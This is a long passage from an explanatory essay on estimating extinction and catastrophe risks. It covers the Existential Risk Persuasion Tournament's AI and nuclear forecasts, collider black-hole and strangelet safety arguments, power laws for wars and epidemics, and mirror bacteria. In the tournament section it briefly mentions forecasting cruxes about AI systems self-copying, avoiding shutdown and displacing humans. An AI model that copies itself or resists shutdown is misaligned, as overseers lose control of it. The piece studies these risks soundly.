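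Calculation is worth doing because it can find some faults before they kill anyone, but that doesn't make the final number reliable. For nuclear war, there is no full-scale case to check an estimate against. Rowe and Beard report that the false-alarm model of Barrett and colleagues gave a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. The top of that range is 7,000 times the bottom, and even that range depends on the model including the right steps.

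Benjamin and colleagues suggest assuming that a system's true risk is at first 2 to 10 times the calculated risk, depending on how new the system is, how rushed its builders are and how much its managers care about safety. They would drop this correction only after at least 125 flights or their equivalent, and only if there are signs that the risk has levelled off. This is sensible for rockets. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the largest correction raises it to one in 100 million, while the example from Ord and colleagues gives one in a million. Ord and colleagues' approach seems better for very small figures, because a forgotten reaction or a wrong unit is no less likely when the calculated risk is smaller.

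## Do good short-range forecasters judge catastrophic risks better?

When engineers can't break a hazard into parts and count the failures, governments mostly have to ask people what they think. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who had excellent records on questions about the next year or two, along with specialists on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It asked everyone how likely humanity was to die out by 2100, and the specialists' median answer was six times the forecasters'. Three years later the institute checked both groups' short-range forecasts and found them about equally accurate.

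### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar, in another post written with the institute, gives these two figures the other way round. But 88 superforecasters answered the main questions about AI, so there must have been more than 80.)

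The participants worked in four stages:

1. Each person gave probabilities and reasons alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their answers with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups could try to persuade each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 interview, the institute's research director explains how it paid participants. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash. For questions with answers by 2030, the institute set money aside for bonuses under a proper scoring rule. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. But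 the published estimates are mainly people's own stated beliefs, which they were not paid for.

"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population below 5,000. These were the median chances by 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 3% |
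| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20%, and the AI specialists put the chance of one from AI at 12%. The main tournament left out some questions about pathogens because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. In a later survey, superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction.

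The two groups agreed almost exactly about asteroids and similar dangers, which Karger takes as a sign that the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything. Geologists and astronomers have a long record of natural hazards, so both groups could start from roughly the same frequencies. The groups had no such record for AI and nuclear war, and their estimates of those risks differed by a factor of seven or eight.

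Waiting will do little to settle who was right. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% forecast of extinction over the experts' 6% by only about 1.05 to 1. Unlike extinction, a catastrophe could leave survivors to score the forecasts, but reaching 2100 without one would favour the superforecasters' 9% over the experts' 20% by only about 1.14 to 1.

### What months of debate changed

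The AI specialists' median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start.

Persuasion may not explain even this much. Karger says that news about AI safety at the time might have reassured the specialists. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* raises dropout as another possible reason, since 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

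Some of the arguments stalled early. Karger describes an expert who relied on the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion went no further. Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly.

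Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, called it puzzling that rational people with money at stake did not converge after months of debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong, which may explain the lack of convergence. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were about the long-term risk from AI.

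This fits the explanation, but it also fits people who sincerely think that AI will become dangerous only after several more decades of progress. The explanation also applies to low estimates. Someone who says 0.1% for 2100 is at least as safe from embarrassment as someone who says 25%, and probably safer, because the forecasts can be scored only if people survive, and then the lower one scores better.

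### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

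| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results are independent. All four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

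The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On these questions and the AI ones, the experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters had, so their better AI forecasts may reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

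Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, though. One was to predict no change, and the other was to predict that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

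A forecaster who habitually expects things to stay as they are will score well on short-range questions where little changes, and will also give extinction a low probability. Her short-range record would not show whether that habit is also reliable for extinction.

### What the missing correlation means

Beard and colleagues had hoped that people could test experts on near events and that the skill would carry over to unprecedented ones. In the tournament, the institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about each long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had all been much more worried than the rest, or much less, that would have been some reason to adopt their view.

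So nobody can use these scores to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Forecasting skill may still be useful for judging extinction risk, for three reasons.

The first is noise. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction. A score based on at most 38 questions also contains a lot of luck, which hides part of any real relationship:

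measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If that share were half, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only 0.14, which a study of this size could easily fail to detect.

Second, the groups of participants were all far more accurate than the public and differed little from one another, so the tournament could not show much about how unskilled forecasters compare with skilled ones.

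The third reason would apply even with thousands of questions. The institute compared people's short-range accuracy with the size of their risk estimates, because nobody can know how accurate those estimates were. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 1%, the best forecasters all say 1%, and the worst are split evenly between 0.1% and 10%. The best forecasters would then judge the risk much better, but on a logarithmic scale the correlation between skill and the size of the estimate would be zero. It would help to know whether the more accurate forecasters agreed more closely with one another, though they might agree only because they had learned the same habits.

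Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, are another possible measure of skill. Participants with better scores gave lower risk estimates. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists, though the specialists' figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. They may have predicted each other well because they already knew each other's views.

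Superforecasters said they would raise their estimates of extinction risk if AI progressed faster, but not to the experts' level. In a survey after the tournament, both groups considered a world in which cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. So even if the two groups agreed about how fast AI will advance, most of their disagreement about extinction risk would remain.

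More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Looking for an early test

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive debate, choosing 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to work together for eight weeks. The worried group were all specialists, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31.

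Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median went from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates, but three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

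The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, like copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

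The arithmetic shows why the figure is so small. The sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding, but it would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent, the estimate after *no* finding has to be

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

A typical sceptic therefore expects their view to have barely changed by 2030. If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, neither can expect the answer to bring them closer on average. For a question to be a good crux, the two sides must expect different answers and both must care about the result. The worried group cared most about research on making AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and about real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not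 important cruxes for either group.

Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population, or very low well-being.

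That agreement is less helpful for testing the forecasts than it looks. If a 30% chance were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe. Some of the difference comes from the broader definition of harm, but the sceptics must also expect most of the danger to come later. Decades without a catastrophe would then fit their view, and would fit the worried group's view almost as well until close to when that group expects trouble.

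The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Forecasting scores from ordinary years can't show which comparison is right for AI, because those years contain no examples of the kind of catastrophe being forecast.

### One in 30 million

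A forecaster can have an excellent record and still be bad at estimating very small probabilities. Under the Brier score, saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty. Saying 1% when the true chance is one in 10,000 adds only about 0.0001, although the estimate is a hundred times too high. A logarithmic score penalizes the second error more heavily than the Brier score does, but detecting the error still takes many cases. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent questions with no event to show that events given a 1% chance were rarer than that. For events given a one-in-a-million chance, it would take about three million.

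People also tend to overestimate rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* explains that this is partly because errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the true chance is 0.01%, a careless answer can be far too high but can't be much too low. Suppose 95 people say 0.01% and five say 1%. Their average is about 0.06%, six times the true chance. Using the median, as the tournament's organisers did, fixes this when only a few people make the mistake, but not when most do.

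Such answers can be unstable, as the institute found when it surveyed several hundred members of the public. They first gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause, which fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The researchers then showed them a list of unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again, this time for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, and the median for any cause fell to one in 15 million.

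The switch to odds came with a list of examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the drop. One reader of the institute's announcement thought that odds make people think of lotteries while percentages make them think of elections. Another blamed the examples, and a follow-up partly supports that explanation. When the researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely", in which case one in 30 million is no more a considered estimate than 2% was.

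The wording would probably affect experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities and many experts already had an opinion on these risks. But the institute had not tested this when Karger gave the interview. Even an effect a thousand times smaller could change an estimate by a factor of 600, far more than the gap between the two groups.

Reference points can also help. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. This is one person and one question, but it shows that researchers can study how people judge small probabilities without a catastrophe, by asking about rare events that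 happen often enough in a large population to be counted.

Karger said that Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind, and that early results from a few hundred people suggested some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. In a 2025 post, the institute said it planned to work on better methods for low-probability forecasts and on a panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly. The panel could build a public track record on AI, which most specialists now lack. Applying either the methods or the track record to extinction would still require extrapolating from events with a known frequency to one without. Karger suggests doing this in smaller steps, for example by asking how likely lightning will be to kill someone 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the rate.

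Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, thinks AI may soon match or beat the best human forecasters. But even an AI system that predicted next year's elections perfectly would give us no more scored forecasts of extinction than a person would, so we would still have to infer its skill at judging extinction risk from its record on short-range questions.

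### Should anyone give a number?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In their view, such figures are speculation that only looks like measurement. An asteroid's path follows known physics, so it can be calculated without relying on past cases. Extinction caused by AI would depend on inventions and human choices, and there is no set of similar events from which to estimate how often it happens. They also point out that governments can't act on every danger someone can imagine, and that nobody expects governments to prepare for an alien invasion.

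The evidence in this section mostly supports their complaint about reliability. The tournament's two groups gave estimates of AI risk that differ by a factor of eight, months of argument barely changed that gap, and changing the question moved the public's answer by a factor of 600,000. A minister who hears "3%" without this context will think the figure is much more reliable than it is.

Karger argues for using numbers because people who avoid them still rely on forecasts, but hide them. A politician who says the risk from AI is "high" might mean 2% or 40%. Asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%. She had sounded less worried than the tournament's experts, but her number was five times theirs. Tetlock complains that "a distinct possibility"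 can mean anything from 20% to 80%, which protects the reputation of whoever says it.

There is some evidence that numbers carry extra information. The Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass killings, cites a four-year experiment in geopolitical forecasting to defend asking its own experts for probabilities. But the questions in that experiment had answers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at Metaculus, also relies on questions that have answers. It replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities make people accountable, because anyone can track who predicts AI progress well. That is true of AI progress, but the institute could not tell from track records on progress whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

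A more modest reason to state numbers is that they make it possible to find out where people disagree. Without the 0.12% and the 20%, the institute could not have calculated that its best early test would close only about 5% of the gap. But a single figure is a poor basis for policy, so Karger suggests running any analysis with both groups' estimates. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't matter much which group is right, and if it changes, the analyst should be less confident. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best available source on future biological disasters, but many of its results depend on which group's forecasts he uses.

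Even a range from one group's median to the other's may be too narrow. The tournament's participants were not a random sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry about extinction. But Karger thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. Three superforecasters refused because they thought the risks were too small to be interesting.

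Suppose a safety programme would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 24 million lives by the experts' estimate and three million by the superforecasters'. A government that thinks saving one million lives would justify the programme's cost can go ahead without deciding which of these two groups is right. But the programme would save only about 27 expected lives by the public's estimate, which puts the chance at one in 30 million.

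Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. This is close to Karger's approach, but with the bottom of the range set near zero. The tournament suggests that people can agree on some priorities even when they disagree about how large the risk is. When participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

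## When can a proxy stand in for the outcome?

A forecaster's short-range record is a proxy indicator, an observable stand-in for skill at judging extinction risk. That record didn't help anyone choose between the tournament's estimates, but some proxies work much better. Miners used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide poisons birds and people in the same way. If the gas was present, a canary collapsed early enough for the miners to get out, and otherwise it usually stayed on its perch.

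A good proxy indicator meets the same three conditions:

1. It shares the mechanism of the outcome.
2. It would look different if the danger were real.
3. It stays informative at the scale that matters.

The same canary gave no warning of a roof collapse, because a weak roof has no effect on a bird.

### Collisions that nature has already run

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would sink into the Earth and slowly consume it. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, asked five physicists to review the danger. Their *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied heavily on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed, and some collide with more energy than the collider can produce.

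About 250,000 cosmic rays a second reach the Earth with enough energy to produce collisions like the collider's, or more than 3 × 10²² over 4.5 billion years. The physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the collider's two main detectors. Cosmic-ray collisions on the Earth have therefore already equalled about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole research programme, and those on the much larger Sun about a billion.

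By the rule of three, 100,000 harmless programmes are still compatible with a chance as high as 3 in 100,000 that the next one ends in disaster. The Sun's record lowers that bound to 3 in a billion. Both figures assume that a cosmic ray has the same effects as a collision in the machine, which would not be true for some black holes.

When two protons meet head-on in the collider, their motions largely cancel, so anything they create could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. A cosmic ray hits something standing still, so whatever it creates carries on at close to the speed of light. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out that an electrically charged black hole made this way would lose energy to the matter around it and stop inside the Earth or, if it was too heavy, inside the Sun. The Earth and the Sun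 have both survived, which is good evidence that charged black holes are harmless or don't exist. But an uncharged one would hit roughly one particle on its way through the Earth and fly off into space.

The Earth would therefore look the same today whether or not cosmic rays create dangerous uncharged black holes. This makes the Earth-only version of the argument the weakest, even without the objection that survivors always find their own planet intact.

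Physicists also had a theoretical reason not to worry. Stephen Hawking had argued that black holes evaporate, and ones this small should vanish almost instantly. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2003 CERN report relied on this argument after physicists' 1999 assurances had proved substantially mistaken. Because nobody had observed the evaporation directly, Giddings and Mangano assumed that it doesn't happen and looked for objects dense enough to stop even an uncharged black hole.

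They chose white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. A typical white dwarf packs roughly the Sun's mass into a ball the size of the Earth, and neutron stars are far denser. The collider could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that made gravity unusually strong at short distances, so the argument has two parts:

- If gravity is unusually strong only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
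- If gravity is unusually strong at distances beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars long ago. Astronomers can see such stars that are at least a billion years old, so these black holes can't exist.

Every possible distance falls under at least one of these cases, and some fall under both. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars.

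The dense stars meet all three conditions. They would trap the same black holes, they would have been destroyed if those black holes were dangerous, and the cosmic rays that hit them are energetic enough to match the collider. A more powerful machine needs a new check. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) provides one for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

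The review was not very independent. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the calculation about dense stars. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN never presented this group as independent, although it had described its 2003 panel that way.

### How small a risk is small enough?

The physicist Adrian Kent had already criticised a similar argument about the Brookhaven collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that its collisions would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The argument for safety was that the Moon has survived billions of years of collisions between iron nuclei. These collisions happen because cosmic rays include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron on its surface and no atmosphere to shield it.

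This is reassuring only if iron collisions are enough like gold ones. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the Brookhaven safety report's view that iron is "nearly as good" for this purpose. Kent had questioned that assumption in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Brookhaven later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues report that the same model explained the particles produced in both copper and gold collisions. This result supports the assumption, but Brookhaven got it by running the collider whose safety was in question.

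Even if the comparison is sound, the Moon's survival rules out less than it seems to. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) shows why, using the safety report's most cautious assumptions. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon by now. For a smaller risk *p*, the expected number is 10,000 × *p*, and the Moon's chance of surviving is e^(−10,000p).

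| Chance that the collider destroys the Earth | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon so far | Chance that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |

The Moon would almost certainly be gone if the risk were high, but its survival would be unsurprising if the risk were 1 in 10,000. The first version of the safety report said a bound of that size left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the authors removed the remark, tightened the bound to about 1 in 100,000 and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

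Kent's main complaint was that nobody had settled that question beforehand. He multiplied each bound by the six billion people then alive. A bound of 1 in 100,000 allows for 60,000 expected deaths. Another team offered a bound of 1 in 50 million and called it safe and stringent, but it still allows for 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

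He also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed below one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. A disaster that killed everyone would have to be about a billion times less likely, or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, to cause no more expected deaths. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers the figure to 10⁻²².

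Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with that of human extinction from a large asteroid, which may be about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He accepted that the benefits of research might justify some risk, but said the research's defenders would then have to argue for that openly instead of calling the risk negligible.

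The comparison of expected deaths is hard to fault, though the value of future generations is more disputable. But counting cosmic rays can't establish a risk as low as 10⁻¹⁵, because the comparison with the collider is much more likely than that to be wrong. Kent stressed that these figures are upper bounds, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. A safety case can combine theory with observation, but we can't simply multiply their chances of error, because the observational bounds rely on some of the same theory.

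### The Moon's record of impacts

The Moon's craters are also a good proxy for asteroid impacts on Earth. The same population of asteroids threatens both bodies, but erosion and moving continents have erased most of Earth's old craters, so the Moon's record is far more complete. An impact there doesn't harm us, so the lunar record can include impacts that would have killed everyone if they had happened here.

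The Moon is less informative about the largest impacts. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. At a steady rate, the Earth would have had about 45 such impacts in 4.5 billion years. The Moon has about a thirteenth of the Earth's area, so it would have had only three or four. Impacts were more frequent early on, so the real totals are higher. Researchers get much better statistics from smaller craters, but they have to extrapolate to the largest ones. We also can't learn from craters how many people an impact would kill.

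Tegmark and Bostrom used other planets as evidence, and these are a similar kind of record, since a planet that had collapsed into a black hole would still pull on its neighbours. But they saw that this record could fail, because if a collapsing planet threw out particles that destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to find the remains.

### From small disasters to large ones

No other planet has a record of wars or epidemics, but the Earth has plenty of small ones. Researchers have often found that the sizes of such events roughly follow a *power law*:

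chance that an event is at least size *x* ∝ x^(−a)

The *tail exponent*, *a*, sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. An event 100 times as large is 100^(−a) times as likely, which is 0.1 if *a* is 0.5 and 0.01 if *a* is 1.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses human height to show how strange power-law distributions are. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured only a few hundred people would probably have no idea that anyone was that tall.

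Clauset studied 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. The 51 largest, each with at least 7,061 battle deaths, fit a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53. (The published exponent is 1.53 because it describes the chance of a war of an exact size. The tail exponent describes the chance of a war at least that large, and is one lower.) If the pattern hasn't changed, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had about 16.6 million.

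The relative calm since the Second World War doesn't show that large wars have become less likely. In Clauset's simulations with constant risk, about 62% of 64-year periods had as few large wars as 1940 to 2003. The calm would have to last about another century before researchers could distinguish it from luck.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls and durations for 182 of them, in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They measured an epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's population killed per year, and found a tail exponent of 0.71. The distribution of intensity kept much the same shape over the centuries, but the number of epidemics varied a great deal. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event at the time and is a once-in-400-years event now. If new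 diseases emerged three times as often, it would be a once-in-127-years event.

The table shows how much the choice of exponent matters.

| Tail exponent | Source of the exponent | Chance of an event 10 times as large, relative to the original | Chance of one 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Round number | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 0.53 | Wars between countries | 0.30 | 0.087 |
| 0.71 | Epidemics | 0.19 | 0.038 |
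| 1 | Round number | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | Separate events within a war | 0.03 | 0.001 |

The last exponent comes from *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019), which explains that single attacks and whole wars follow different power laws. Extrapolating from attacks would give a multiplier almost 100 times smaller than extrapolating from wars.

In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now happen on average once in less than 12,000 years if a vaccine took a year to arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Killing half the world's population in a year would take about 88 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza. An exponent of 0.71 implies a pandemic that intense about once in 9,600 years. An exponent of 0.5 gives about 3,700 years, and an exponent of 1 gives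 about 35,000. The records cover only 345 years, so they can't show whether the curve holds for events this rare.

The distribution of event sizes might not even be a power law. Beard and colleagues mention researchers who assume a power law for deaths from biological weapons, and another who assumes an exponential curve for influenza pandemics. If an event has a 1% chance of exceeding some size, the exponential curve puts its chance of exceeding 100 times that size at 10⁻²⁰⁰. The two curves can look similar over the range where there are data.

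A power law for war deaths also can't hold beyond the number of people alive. If extended far enough, Clauset's curve gives more than a 1% chance per century of a war with 16.6 billion battle deaths, twice the world's population. Clauset doesn't extend it that far, but using it to estimate the risk of human extinction from war would require extending it to half that number.

The largest events may also have different causes. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined how battle deaths changed from year to year between 1946 and 2008. Overall, a war's yearly toll was about as likely to grow tenfold as to shrink tenfold. But the toll tended to fall in very large civil wars, so a curve based on smaller civil wars would predict too many huge ones. Wars between countries had a persistent risk of escalating further, though only 18 in the data lasted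 more than a year.

An all-out nuclear war could differ even more from the wars in these records. It could kill hundreds of millions of people without years of fighting, and many more could starve in the cold afterwards. The data on nineteenth-century wars would be the same whether or not someone later invented such a weapon, so those wars are a poor proxy for a nuclear war. Similarly, old epidemics are better evidence about natural diseases than about designed pathogens. In both cases, extrapolation can at least show that disasters somewhat larger than those on record shouldn't surprise anyone.

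### A danger that nobody has observed

There is nothing similar to count for mirror bacteria. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of scientists (38 of them, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in the journal *Science* that doing so could endanger people, animals and plants.

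The concern about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, comes from reasoning about mechanisms. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria, and some of the organisms that eat them, might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. If so, mirror bacteria could spread widely with little to stop them. Known biology supports the separate steps, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

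Researchers can test some of these steps using mirror molecules, which share part of the mechanism but can't reproduce. The results could strengthen the warning or weaken it, as they would if immune cells attacked the molecules vigorously. But a molecule in a test tube can't compete for food or spread through a forest, so such tests are much less informative about a living organism. The apparent absence of mirror life in nature is also weak evidence of safety, because mirror life might have arisen and failed, which would be reassuring, or it might never have arisen.

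A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly to compete, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Building a complete mirror cell is also far beyond what anyone can do now. Even so, few scientists seem to want to try. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" it shouldn't happen. They could all be making the same mistake, but Glass has no obvious reason to exaggerate, since restrictions would affect his own field.

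Agreeing on where research should stop is harder. Mirror molecules might make better medicines, but work on them also brings a mirror cell closer. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists who expect mirror organisms to become possible want governments to ban the research or restrict it heavily. In November 2026, the policy research organisation RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* to give officials a shared set of facts before they discuss rules. The guide estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, which leaves some time to test the doubtful steps with molecules before anyone can build the organism.

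## What can be learned when one mistake ends the learning?

Chemists can study mirror molecules because an unexpected result in a test tube won't kill everyone. But sometimes the only direct way to find out what an action does is to try it, and trying it could be fatal. Suppose someone has 100 untried actions to choose from, and each has an independent 1% chance of killing her. If she tries them all to find the best one, her chance of surviving to use the answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If she stops after ten, her chance of surviving is about 90%, but there is a 90% chance that the best action is among those she didn't try.

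Computer scientists have studied this trade-off mathematically, mostly in AI systems, but much of their reasoning applies to anyone who learns by acting and seeing what happens.

### Why most guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable

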